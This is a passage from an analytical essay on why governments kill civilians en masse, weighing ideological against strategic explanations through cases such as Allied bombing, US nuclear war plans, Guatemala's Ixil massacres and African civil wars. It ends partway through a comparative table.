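Leader Maynard argues that ideology played a part in the Allied campaigns. Area bombing is one of the four main cases in his book, along with Stalin's repression, Guatemala and Rwanda. He argues that the politics of war and national security are as ideological as any other politics, because people with different ideas see different threats and remedies in the same situation. Two ideas that may have shaped Allied decisions in this way are the doctrine that bombing could break a nation's will and the belief that enemy civilians shared their government's guilt.

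Both ideas had influential supporters. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force for most of the 1920s, claimed in 1919, without good evidence, that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by twenty to one. The German Blitz later killed more than 40,000 British civilians without breaking British morale, but Trenchard argued in May 1941 that Germans would withstand bombing less well than the British had. In the earlier inequality, this doctrine raised r_k, the share of the danger that leaders expected killing to remove.

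LeMay said after the war that there were no innocent civilians. An American air intelligence officer wrote in July 1945 that "there are no civilians in Japan". He had some basis for this, because the Japanese government had recently made most adults liable to serve in a volunteer corps against an invasion. But his claim also covered young children, who were not liable to serve.

The best evidence for Leader Maynard's view may be LeMay's predecessor, Haywood Hansell. Hansell faced the same enemy, weather and pressure for results, but he believed in precision bombing and was reluctant to burn cities, so the situation alone did not determine the decision. But his superiors replaced him partly because his methods were not producing results, so the pressures of the war influenced whose ideas prevailed. American officers had generally entered the war committed to precision bombing, and many abandoned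 it in practice when it failed.

Downes's later cases do not settle the matter. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the Al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad, believing it to be a command center, and killed 200 to 300 civilians sheltering there. American officials then put Baghdad off-limits, and aircraft struck few targets in the city for the rest of the war. Downes attributes such restraint to quick victories over weak opponents, which leave democracies no need to kill civilians. But American ideas about bombing and the accuracy of the bombs had both changed since 1945, so the case could also support Leader Maynard's argument.

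Trenchard's doctrine fits Leader Maynard's broad definition of ideology but not Harff's narrower one, because the doctrine did not single out any category of people. British airmen had expected bombing to break Londoners' morale too. The idea of collective guilt comes closer to Harff's definition, since it makes a whole population a legitimate target. But Allied leaders did not treat that guilt as a reason to keep killing Germans or Japanese after the war.

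### Killing that surrender could stop

The United States had the most power over Japanese civilians after August 1945, when Japan could no longer fight back. A government that wanted them dead would have used that power to kill them, but the occupation authorities imported food. Dower describes how quickly wartime hatred gave way to cooperation.

The Allied campaigns are strong evidence that leaders can kill hundreds of thousands of civilians without an exclusionary ideology. They are much weaker evidence about extermination, because the killing was coercive. Hansell's example also counts against the idea that military pressure is enough regardless of the commander's beliefs.

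However, coercion has no inherent limit on how many civilians it kills. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, and American commanders were planning further raids when Japan accepted defeat. If a government refuses to give in and its enemy keeps bombing, civilian deaths could approach those of an extermination campaign even though nobody intended to kill everyone.

A security motive can lead more directly to the destruction of a group when a state wants to annex the group's land. Surrender does not satisfy a state that wants the land without its inhabitants, because they could still rebel later. Downes's example is the war in Palestine between 1947 and 1949, when about 700,000 Palestinian Arabs fled or were expelled by Jewish, and later Israeli, forces. The great majority survived. Driving people out usually achieves the purpose more easily than killing them all, as long as they have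 somewhere to go and the conqueror does not expect them to return with an army. The wish for the land itself often comes from a belief about which nation it belongs to.

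## Nuclear plans to kill civilians by the million

American nuclear planning grew out of the bombing of Japan. General Thomas Power led the Tokyo raid of March 1945. From 1957 to 1964 he headed the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which operated the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles. He also directed the staff that wrote the first unified American plan for nuclear war.

Counterforce targeting aims nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, while countervalue targeting aims at cities and industry. In the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, estimated that a Soviet attack in 1971 would kill 3 to 5% of the US population as a side effect if it spared cities, and 30 to 45% if it hit both military and urban targets.

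Counterforce has its own dangers. It gives each side a reason to strike first, because missiles are worth hitting only before they launch. The list of targets also keeps growing. According to the National Security Archive (2018), which publishes declassified US documents, the Pentagon asked for more warheads as it identified more Soviet nuclear sites.

### The first unified war plan

Before 1960 each American armed service planned its own nuclear strikes, and the services often picked the same targets. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, combined their plans. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) reconstructs it from declassified files. If the United States struck first, on warning of a Soviet attack, it would send more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If the Soviets struck first, the American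 forces on alert would send 1,706 weapons to 725 targets.

Most of the targets were military, but they included at least 130 cities. The planners called this combination the "optimum mix". It came from a government study. According to George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, the study found that the United States would have to kill over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese to prevail.

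The planners also wanted to be nearly certain of destroying each target, which pushed the death toll up. They sought 97% assurance for 202 of the aim points. If each weapon has a 75% chance of arriving, which is close to what they assumed, two weapons give a 94% chance that at least one gets through and three give 98%, so reaching 97% takes three. On average, more than two of the three will explode. McNamara saw the problem at his first briefing in February 1961 and thought the fallout could be "fantastic".

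The planners counted only damage from blast and ignored fire and radiation. Their criteria required three 80-kiloton weapons for a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with a single 22-kiloton weapon in 1945. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, objected that the planners gave no credit for weapons that missed, even though "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Eisenhower said the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he had already backed the process that produced it. The plan took effect in April 1961.

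### How many people the planners expected to kill

In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the U.S. armed services, estimated that an attack with the full U.S. nuclear force would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, 104 million Chinese and 2.6 million Poles (Unredacted, *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets*, 2011). Fred Kaplan, who read Burke's files before the Navy reclassified them, put the Soviet and Chinese dead at 285 million.

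The best-known estimate is much higher. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, a Defense Department consultant who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, drafted a question for President Kennedy to send to the Joint Chiefs: how many people would their plans kill in the Soviet Union and China? Ellsberg expected them to have no answer. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), he recalls that they promptly sent a graph showing 275 million deaths within hours and 325 million within six months.

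The answer to a second question, about deaths in the rest of the world, added roughly 100 million in Eastern Europe, up to 100 million in Western Europe depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries near the communist bloc. Ellsberg gives the total as about 600 million, here and in his later book *The Doomsday Machine*. He thinks the true toll would have been a billion or more, because the estimates left out fire.

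Burr (2023) compares Ellsberg's figure of 600 million deaths with the 212 million Soviet and Chinese deaths in the June 1961 report, and calls the documentary record for Ellsberg's figure "elusive". The gap is much smaller for the Soviet Union and China alone, where Ellsberg's figure is 275 million immediate deaths, close to Kaplan's 285 million. The other 300 million deaths are less certain because they rest on Ellsberg's memory of a document that researchers have not found, though heavy fallout outside the target countries is plausible.

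### Assured destruction

McNamara wanted to limit how many weapons the services could ask for, so he set a standard of "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a Soviet surprise attack. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he first defined this as killing 25 to 30% of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of its industry. In December 1964, in *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, he told President Johnson that it seemed "reasonable" to assume that 55 million deaths, about a quarter of the population, would be enough. The later standard was 20 to 25% of the population and half of industry.

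Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis office, explained the reasoning in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarizes. Systems Analysis calculated how many people a given number of one-megaton warheads would kill, and how much industry they would destroy, if delivered after a Soviet attack. The last column below follows from their figures.

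| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Extra deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |

The first warheads would hit the largest cities, and later ones would hit smaller and smaller towns. Doubling the number of warheads from 400 to 800 would destroy only another 1% of industry. The staff therefore set the standard near the point where extra warheads would add little destruction. *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) shows that by 1965 they were estimating the program's cost on the assumption that 400 one-megaton warheads had to reach Soviet cities.

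Nobody had shown that Soviet leaders would accept losing 15% of their people but not 25%. McNamara admitted in 1964 that the question had no precise answer. William Kaufmann, who advised McNamara, later called the standard "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. The Air Force wanted at least 2,400 Minuteman missiles, but McNamara settled on 1,000. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described that as a number Congress would find acceptably large.

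In this reasoning, the purpose of the weapons was to kill Soviet civilians, and their cost was measured in dollars. McNamara was trying to buy fewer weapons than his generals wanted, and he limited the planned killing mainly because killing more people would not have been worth the money.

The United States used assured destruction more to guide weapons purchases than to choose targets. The next war plan, SIOP-63, assigned only 18% of its weapons to cities and industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But many military targets were in or near cities, and weapons that explode at ground level spread fallout over long distances.

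### Countries outside the war

SIOP-62 treated the communist countries as a single enemy. When General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, learned that the first strikes would kill tens of millions of Chinese, he asked Power whether the plan could leave out China if China was not fighting. Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup said a plan to kill millions of Chinese when it wasn't their war was not the American way. Burr takes the exchange from Kaplan's account, but Shoup's written objection survives in the declassified files.

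Other deaths would have been side effects. The Poles would have died because the Soviet Union had air defenses in Poland. Ellsberg says that fallout from strikes on the submarine pens at Leningrad would have wiped out neutral Finland.

The planners rarely described these people in hateful terms. They wrote of "urban-industrial targets", "designated ground zeros" and "damage criteria". The Joint Chiefs did speak of imposing "adequate punishment on Red China" for aggression, which sounds less detached. Ellsberg drank beer with some of the colonels who worked on the plans, and remembers them as ordinary, conscientious and patriotic. Their plans appalled him, so he had little reason to flatter them, but a friend's impression doesn't prove that they weren't prejudiced.

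Anticommunism could still have shaped the plans without anyone hating Russians or Chinese. It probably made a Soviet victory seem almost as bad as a nuclear war, which raises L (the loss a leader fears) in the earlier inequality. It probably also encouraged planners to see China and the Soviet Union as a "Sino-Soviet bloc" even after the two had begun to split.

But anticommunism did not imply that the victims deserved to die. In 1959 Congress passed a resolution on "captive nations" that listed Poland, Ukraine and mainland China among the nations that communists had subjugated. The United States was therefore preparing to kill tens of millions of people whom it officially regarded as victims of its enemy. This is hard to reconcile with the view that planners must first exclude a population from the moral community, unless indifference to foreigners counts as doing so.

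Anticommunism also cannot explain why SIOP-62 was so large, because the officers who wanted a smaller plan were anticommunist too. Burke was so hostile to communism that he insulted the Air Force's leaders by accusing them of using communist methods. The Soviet Union, with the opposite ideology, later built a similar arsenal. The size of the American plan owed more to rivalry between the services, the demand for near certainty and the number of weapons available. China was included partly for a bureaucratic reason, since Power's staff had designed the plan to run as a whole. Later versions let presidents withhold strikes on China, although the United States was no less anticommunist.

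### A threat is not a massacre

The declared purpose of these plans was to prevent a war. By the earlier distinction between victim and target, Soviet civilians were the intended victims and the Soviet government was the target. The threat was coercive and could work only if nobody carried it out.

After a Soviet attack, however, killing 55 million Soviet civilians could not have deterred that attack or brought back any Americans. It might have weakened the Soviet war effort or stopped further strikes, but SIOP-62 was poorly designed for bargaining because it kept no forces in reserve and gave Soviet leaders little chance to surrender before most of the weapons arrived. McNamara's aim of destroying the Soviet Union as a "national society" also comes close to meeting Harff's test for geno-/politicide, which is whether the killers mean to stop a group from functioning as a social body. A security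 motive had led officials to plan killing on a scale close to extermination, though they did not aim to kill every Soviet citizen.

Plans are weaker evidence than killings, because some of the officials who approved these plans may have intended never to use them, or might have refused when the time came. After one briefing on the likely death tolls, Kennedy remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race", according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), but he kept the weapons on alert.

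American leaders also rejected preventive war, which means attacking an enemy before it grows stronger. The option was most tempting in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when the Soviet Union had few or no nuclear weapons. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he publicly offered to destroy the Soviet bomb program and said he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilization. That April, NSC-68, an alarmed government review of the Soviet threat, had argued that a surprise attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender. It also argued that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, though the public would probably rally behind the war.

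Preemption, or striking because an enemy attack seems imminent, remained in the war plans. The American Prospect (1994) reports that military and intelligence leaders gave Kennedy an assessment of plans for a preemptive strike in July 1961, when some of them apparently believed the United States had a temporary lead in missiles. But the Joint Chiefs had estimated a month earlier that such a strike would severely damage only 42% of the Soviet strategic attack forces.

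American leaders rejected preventive war even though they felt severely threatened and had the means to kill millions. This is evidence against the claim that threat alone is sufficient for mass killing. It is still consistent with the more careful strategic account, because a leader who expects a first strike to fail, or to bring the Soviet army into Western Europe, has good reason to hold back whether or not he cares about Soviet civilians.

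### Public support for a nuclear strike

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan and Valentino asked whether the American public would restrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons. Their survey, which the polling firm YouGov ran in 2015, presented a choice like the one Truman faced in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender.

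Of the respondents, 56% preferred to use the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 59% said they would approve if the president used it. When it would kill 2 million civilians, 48% preferred the strike, but about 60% would still approve. When Sagan and Valentino replaced the nuclear bomb with a conventional attack that would also kill 100,000, 67% preferred the attack. About 40% preferred the bomb even when they could choose a negotiated peace instead.

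These results partly fit the strategic account, since many people would accept the killing of foreign civilians to save their own soldiers. But calculation was not the respondents' only motive. Those who supported the death penalty were more likely to favor the strike, and many who favored it held Iranian civilians partly responsible for their government's actions. Iran had also been an American enemy for decades, so the survey cannot show how people would treat a population they had no feelings about.

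Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found that people became less willing to bomb civilians when they first considered whether it was legal or ethical. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later found that inhibitions against such attacks were also limited in Britain, France and Israel. But it is easy to approve a hypothetical attack, and a real president would hear from lawyers, allies and generals before deciding.

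### Taboo or prudence

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders gradually came to see first use as wrong, and that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain their restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq, although the enemies it fought there had none. In 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a "tabu" on atomic weapons that the administration would somehow have to destroy. His complaint is good evidence that the inhibition existed, because he wanted to be rid of it.

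Others attribute this restraint more to prudence. T. V. Paul prefers to speak of a "tradition" of non-use, which leaders uphold largely because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a dangerous precedent. North Korea and North Vietnam also had powerful allies. In 1967 a group of physicists advising the Pentagon concluded that tactical nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam, and that American bases would be highly vulnerable if the other side obtained them. In 1991 the United States could defeat Iraq without nuclear weapons.

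Truman's behavior in August 1945 is harder to explain by prudence alone, because Japan could not retaliate in kind. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, according to the diary of his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace. Japan had offered that day to surrender on one condition, so he also had a diplomatic reason to pause. Yet American aircraft kept bombing Japanese cities with conventional weapons until the surrender. Like the survey's respondents, he seems to have been more reluctant to use atomic weapons than to kill civilians.

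## How ideology turns civilians into legitimate targets

Leader Maynard asks where leaders' fears come from, a question the strategic account leaves open. He describes mass killing as "ideologically radicalised security politics". The people who order it have familiar aims, such as defeating an enemy or protecting the state, and they usually act through armies, police forces and intelligence services. But they hold extreme beliefs about who the enemy is and what it takes to defeat them that make unarmed people look like legitimate targets.

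In King's College London's *New book examines the factors that drive people to commit atrocity* (2022), he describes mass killings as strategies for security, with "very few exceptions". On this view, they are seldom part of a plan for a perfect society. Even Stalin's terror of the 1930s, he argues, was mainly an attempt to secure the Soviet state against enemies its leaders thought they saw. But not every ruthless government would resort to mass killing in the same position. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it badly weakened when Germany invaded four years later, and in almost any crisis the practical case for sparing civilians is at least as good as the case for killing them. The crisis alone therefore cannot explain what leaders choose.

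People can accept such beliefs without being fanatics. In an earlier article, *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2014), Leader Maynard stresses that nearly everyone relies on officials, news media and neighbors for what they know about politics, especially national security, where few people can check anything for themselves. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. Leader Maynard cites the administrator of a village that kept Muslims out, who said they were violent and multiplied "like crazy". He had never met a Muslim and thanked Facebook for giving him true information.

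### Six hardline ideas

Leader Maynard calls the people who promote mass killing "security hardliners" and identifies six ideas that recur in their arguments. Most of the examples below come from his 2014 article, which lists slightly different versions of these ideas.

The belief that civilians are a threat often starts from a claim about some of them. A Rwandan army memorandum warned of "Tutsi inside or outside the country, extremist and nostalgic for power". Taken literally, this covered only extremists, but it gave soldiers no way to tell which Tutsi were extremists, and in 1994 the militias killed people for being Tutsi.

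Hardliners also see the victims as guilty of serious crimes. A former member of a Nazi police battalion that shot Jews recalled that he had "believed the propaganda that all Jews were criminals" and blamed them for Germany's decline. He said it therefore never entered his mind to disobey. Belief in the victims' guilt can justify killing them even when fear of them cannot, because people may want to punish someone who can no longer hurt them.

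Another idea is that the victims share no identity with "us". General Lothar von Trotha, who commanded the German campaign against the Herero in what is now Namibia, expressed an extreme version when he declared that no war could be conducted humanely "against nonhumans". Leader Maynard called this idea dehumanization in his 2014 list, but by 2022 he had widened it to any denial of common identity. The wider version covers victims who are cast as foreigners but not as animals. In 1978, for example, the Khmer Rouge accused people in eastern Cambodia of having "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds" and killed perhaps 100,000 of them or more.

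Three of the ideas concern the violence itself. One presents killing as a duty that takes toughness. During Stalin's campaign against the kulaks, the supposedly rich peasants, party members were told to "throw your bourgeois humanitarianism out of the window", so anyone who hesitated looked weak or disloyal.

Another argument is that the killing will bring enormous benefits later. In one statement, the Nazi side promised that after the war "the great peace will come for which all peoples are hoping", and that no sacrifice was too great for it. Leader Maynard argues that people who reason this way weigh certain deaths now against speculative gains without discounting those gains for their uncertainty.

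The last idea is that there is no alternative to killing. In January 1851 Peter Burnett, the governor of California, told the state legislature that a war of extermination would continue until the Indians were extinct, and that this was "beyond the power or wisdom of man to avert". He said he regretted it. The state later paid for militia expeditions that killed Indians. Burnett's regret may not have been sincere, but he could make this argument without hating anyone.

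These examples show that perpetrators used the ideas, but not that the ideas caused the killing. They all come from places where mass killing happened, and politicians in many other countries have called minorities dangerous or criminal without killing them. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* offers the list as an illustrative model and does not claim that every atrocity needs all six.

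### What the ideas do to a leader's calculation

The inequality from the strategic account helps show how these beliefs could matter. In the original example, the leader would lose 100 units if attacked. Killing would itself lose him 15 units more than the best alternative, and it looked better only if he put the chance of attack, q, above 0.6.

A threat narrative raises q, the leader's estimate of the chance of attack. A leader who would otherwise put that chance at 40% might put it at 80% if he believes that every member of the group is a secret soldier. That belief alone takes him past the 60% threshold. The other ideas lower the threshold instead, as these invented numbers show.

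| Belief | Change in the example | Killing looks better if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None of the six ideas | None | 0.60 |
| Restraint is weak or disloyal | The alternative's cost, c_a, rises from 5 to 10 | 0.40 |
| Killing will bring later benefits | Killing gains an extra 10 units | 0.20 |
| Alternatives fail | The risk the alternative removes, r_a, falls from 0.70 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The victims are guilty or alien, so their deaths hardly count | The cost of killing, c_k, falls from 20 to 8 | 0.12 |
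| Alternatives fail and the victims' deaths hardly count | Both of the changes above | 0.04 |

The last row matters most because hardliners usually hold several of these ideas at once. A leader who believes that nothing else works, and who gives little weight to the victims' deaths, would kill rather than accept a 5% chance of attack. He would still be weighing the downsides of killing against its benefits, like the leader in the first row.

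Future benefits can lead a leader to prefer killing even without a threat, if he ignores how unlikely they are. Suppose that killing has a 5% chance of producing a gain of 200 units. A careful leader values that at 10, as in the table. A leader who does not discount it counts the full 200, far more than the 15 units he loses by killing rather than choosing the alternative. He then prefers to kill even if q is zero, though he may still describe the gain as lasting security.

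Disregard for the victims also makes it easier to go from killing part of a group to killing all of it. In the earlier example, killing the rest of the group in addition to the men of fighting age removed another 5% of the risk but cost another 8 units, so a calculating leader never did it. If he cares so little about these people that the cost falls to 2, he will do it whenever he puts q above 0.4.

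However, c_k can be low without any ideology, because a leader may not care about strangers, or about anyone. The strategic account also applies to such a leader, and the inequality is the same whether c_k is low because of his indifference or because of a doctrine that the victims deserve to die. The difference would probably show up in his officers and soldiers, who are unlikely to all share his indifference and may need a reason to kill children.

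### Guatemala's massacres of Maya villagers

Leader Maynard chose Guatemala partly because the mass killing there looks strategic, and so should be hard for a theory about ideology to explain. At least 200,000 people died in the civil war between 1960 and 1996. A UN-sponsored truth commission found the government responsible for more than 90% of the deaths, disappearances and other violations (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

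The worst violence came in the early 1980s, in the Maya highlands. General Efraín Ríos Montt took power in a coup in March 1982 and was ousted in another 17 months later. *Judging a Dictator*, a report on his trial, calls his rule the bloodiest period of the war. In 2013 a Guatemalan court convicted him of genocide over 15 massacres in the region of the Ixil, a Maya people, in which soldiers killed 1,771 unarmed men, women and children. The National Security Archive had supplied the prosecution with army records of an operation called Sofía. The constitutional court overturned the conviction on a technicality ten days after the verdict, and Ríos Montt died in 2018 before a retrial had finished.

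The strategic account explains a good deal of this. The guerrillas had perhaps 6,000 fighters at their height and many more supporters, most of them in Maya villages. Rebels had overthrown the government of nearby Nicaragua in 1979, so Guatemala's officers had some reason to fear a revolution. The army attacked the Maya only in some areas. The truth commission found acts of genocide in four regions, all places where the army believed the guerrillas had strong support. Leaders who wanted to cut the guerrillas off from civilian support would have chosen such places too.

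The army also wanted to govern the survivors. It forced village men into civil patrols. *Guatemala* (1999), the report of the Commission for Historical Clarification, the country's truth commission, holds the state responsible for the patrols' crimes wherever officers organized or directed the patrols or knew what they did. General Héctor Gramajo, who helped plan the 1982 campaign, later described it to the anthropologist Jennifer Schirmer as a more economical method. The army would provide development for 70% of the population and kill 30%, whereas the earlier strategy had been to kill 100%. Even if he did not mean the percentages literally, he was describing killing as a tool that an army can use to a greater or lesser extent.

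But officers still had to decide that villagers counted as the enemy. The commission found that the "internal enemy" in army doctrine was broad enough to cover peaceful opponents as well as guerrillas. In February 1982 the CIA reported that the army believed the entire Ixil population was on the guerrillas' side, and that the army could be expected to spare neither fighters nor civilians. That summer Francisco Bianchi, Ríos Montt's press secretary, told reporters that the Indians whom soldiers had killed were not innocent, because they had sold out to subversion. The belief the CIA described and Bianchi's remark reflect two of the hardline ideas, that a whole people is a threat and that it is guilty.

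The commission also concluded that the state had deliberately exaggerated a limited insurgent threat to justify large-scale repression. This finding fits neither explanation well, because the army was not in a desperate situation if the guerrillas were too weak to take power, and commanders had not been misled by their own threat narrative if they exaggerated on purpose. Leader Maynard can accept some of this, because he thinks leaders may use an ideology cynically to persuade their followers. The CIA's report suggests that many officers did believe the Ixil were hostile, so the army probably included both people who believed the threat narrative and people who used it to manipulate others.

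The killing of children is hardest to explain by strategy alone. The commission pointed out that young children could not have been military targets, and it treated their deaths as evidence that the army intended to destroy certain Maya groups in part. Murdering children may terrify the next village into obedience, but that does not explain massacres in which soldiers tried to leave nobody alive to spread the news. Survivors reported soldiers saying that they had to destroy the guerrillas' "seed". This is a kind of security reasoning, but it assumes that a Maya child will inherit an allegiance, and few armies assume that about their own people's children.

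The commission considered a military motive compatible with genocide. It reasoned that an army that destroys an ethnic group to win a war still intends to destroy the group. In the terms used earlier, Guatemala's army exterminated some communities to control a region.

In an earlier campaign, between 1966 and 1968, the Guatemalan army, which was just as anticommunist then, fought a much smaller guerrilla force in the east of the country and killed several thousand people. Most of them were Ladinos, Guatemalans who do not identify as indigenous. So the army did not need ethnic contempt to kill civilians in large numbers. But it did not wipe out hundreds of villages in the east, as it did in the highlands. Contempt for the Maya may explain the difference, though the highland guerrillas were also far stronger, and comparing the two campaigns cannot separate these explanations.

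Leader Maynard writes that army massacres in the 1970s prompted many Maya to join the guerrillas, and he counts this as a sign that mass killing was a poor response to the insurgency. By 1984 the army had broken the guerrillas' hold on most of the highlands, and they never recovered their strength. The early massacres seem to have backfired, but the later, much larger ones seem to have worked in narrow military terms. So officers who expected mass killing to succeed in 1982 were not obviously deluded, even if the threat was smaller than they claimed and milder methods might have been enough.

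### Goldhagen's stronger claim

Daniel Goldhagen gives hatred a much larger role. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), he argues that most Germans had long held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, the belief that Jews were so evil and dangerous that Germany had to be rid of them. In his view, ordinary Germans needed no pressure to kill Jews once the Nazi state gave them the opportunity, because they believed it was right.

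Goldhagen claimed that antisemitism was a sufficient motive for the Holocaust, but he accepted that the killing also needed a state to organize it. The common objection that Germans had been antisemitic for generations before the Holocaust does not account for this second point. A better objection is that Germans also killed on a huge scale where antisemitism could not have been the motive. They shot around three million Soviet prisoners of war or let them die, and doctors murdered some 200,000 disabled people, many of them Germans. Goldhagen could attribute these killings to other prejudices. But if many different prejudices can lead to mass killing, the particular German hatred he described explains less of it.

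Research on how much propaganda influenced the killers supports neither Goldhagen nor the view that beliefs were irrelevant. Eurozine's *When is speech dangerous* describes the historian Omer Bartov's study of German soldiers' letters and army communications, which found that many soldiers had absorbed Nazi ideas, though to varying degrees. It also cites an estimate that a radio station's broadcasts caused about 10% of participation in the Rwandan genocide. That is a large effect for one station, but about 90% of participation had other causes, which could include the same ideas reaching people by other routes.

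In Guatemala, the killers did not need to spread their ideas to the public. In *Painting the Maya Red*, the journalist Frank Smyth quotes the genocide scholar Vahakn Dadrian on the crucial part that officers "intensely committed" to their regimes' ideologies played in the Holocaust and the Armenian genocide. Smyth notes that Guatemala's army also had a doctrine but, unlike the Nazis or Rwanda's extremists, did not spread it to the whole population. Popular hatred of the kind Goldhagen described therefore cannot be a general requirement for genocide. Leader Maynard reports that evidence of longstanding hatred is surprisingly scarce in most mass killings.

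### Whether "ideology is necessary" is true by definition

Leader Maynard's own claim has the weakness of being harder to test than Goldhagen's, which is specific enough to be wrong. Leader Maynard defines ideology so widely that even a belief about military necessity can count, so it is hard to imagine a mass killing that would refute his claim.

The strategic and ideological accounts are hardest to tell apart when leaders believe they have no alternative to killing. Suppose a government tries negotiation and ordinary policing, sees both fail, and concludes that only killing is left. Valentino would call this a last resort and count it in favor of the strategic account, while Leader Maynard would classify the same belief as one of his six hardline ideas. The two theories differ here only if the belief goes beyond the evidence, so that someone with the same information but a different outlook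 would have rejected it.

Leader Maynard replies that the argument is circular only when researchers infer the ideas from the killing they want to explain. He looks for the ideas in sources from before the violence, and says that in his cases the main justifications were already there. Hardliners and moderates often face the same crisis, and he also makes the testable prediction that moderates in power will "almost always" choose a less extreme response, even if it is still harsh.

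The Rwandan case partly supports his argument. In April 1994 the reformist Hutu officers faced the same rebel army as the hard-liners, but fought the Presidential Guard instead of joining the genocide. In Guatemala, Vice President Francisco Villagrán Kramer resigned in 1980 to protest the government's repression, though he knew about the insurgency as well as anyone. But rivals inside a government differ in their interests as well as their ideas. Rwanda's reformists could expect a share of power under the peace agreement that the hard-liners wanted to destroy, so each side had selfish reasons for its position.

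There is also a risk of labeling people "hardliners" or "moderates" after the fact. American air commanders entered the war favoring precision bombing, and many later burned cities. If we call them hardliners because they burned cities, the prediction about moderates can never fail. If we call them moderates because of what they believed in 1941, the prediction failed in Japan, or at least the war changed their ideas, which makes those ideas partly an effect of the circumstances. Leader Maynard accepts that crises radicalize people and that ideology and crisis reinforce each other. This is plausible, but it makes ideology's separate contribution harder to measure.

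Reviewers of Leader Maynard's book have stressed different parts of his theory. Thomas Peak, writing in *International Affairs* in 2023, took him to argue that extreme, totalitarian or hateful ideologies "are not necessary" for hardline security politics to become dominant. The reviewer for *Choice* took him to argue that ideologies provide the worldview "necessary for genocide or mass killing to occur". Both summaries are accurate, because Leader Maynard mostly denies that mass killing needs hatred or an exclusionary ideology in Harff's sense, but also denies that a threat is enough regardless of what leaders believe.

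The second denial depends on crises that did not end in mass killing, where Leader Maynard's evidence is thinnest. All four of his detailed case studies are mass killings, and he discusses crises that ended without one in his theoretical chapters. He defends tracing causes within each case, as a detective would. That method can show that Guatemalan officers believed the Ixil were enemies before they killed them, but not how often other officers believed something similar about a minority and held back. He leaves a fuller treatment of crises without mass killing to later research and recommends several comparative studies that include them, such as Straus's.

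## Why some African governments at war held back from genocide

Straus argues that theories based only on cases of genocide predict far too many, because conditions such as civil war, autocratic rule and ethnic division are common and genocide is rare. Statistical forecasts also predict too many. He thinks they can narrow the world's 193 countries down to ten or fifteen, but cannot be used to identify which of those will see mass killing, or when.

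In *Retreating from the Brink* (2012), Straus argued that researchers should study these false alarms, which he calls negative cases, and ask what restrained the leaders. He recounts in *Killing Campaigns* that the work for his next book, *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), began in Côte d'Ivoire and took eight years. He added Mali and Senegal as negative cases and compared all three countries with Rwanda and with Darfur, in western Sudan.

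All five states became independent between 1956 and 1962, so their first leaders had to say who belonged to the nation and whom the state served. Straus calls these official accounts founding narratives. To trace them, he built a database of presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005. The early speeches came decades before the wars he wanted to explain.

| War | Armed threat | Founding narrative | What leaders said of the enemy | Violence against civilians |
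|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2002–2011 | Rebels took the northern half of the country in 2002; their side captured the president in 2011 | Félix Houphouët-Boigny's multiethnic nation, open to migrants | Terrorists with foreign backers, though the rebels' leader became prime minister in 2007 | Massacres by both sides; about 3,000 deaths in 2010–11 |
| Mali, 1990–1996 | Tuareg rebels in the far north; the capital was safe | A nation that settles disputes through dialogue | Malians with grievances | Soldiers and militias massacred Tuareg and Arabs; probably a few thousand deaths |
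| Senegal, since 1982 | Separatists in the southern region of Casamance; the capital was safe | Léopold Senghor's pluralism | Separatists, as distinct from the people of Casamance | Torture and executions by the army; several thousand deaths on all sides |
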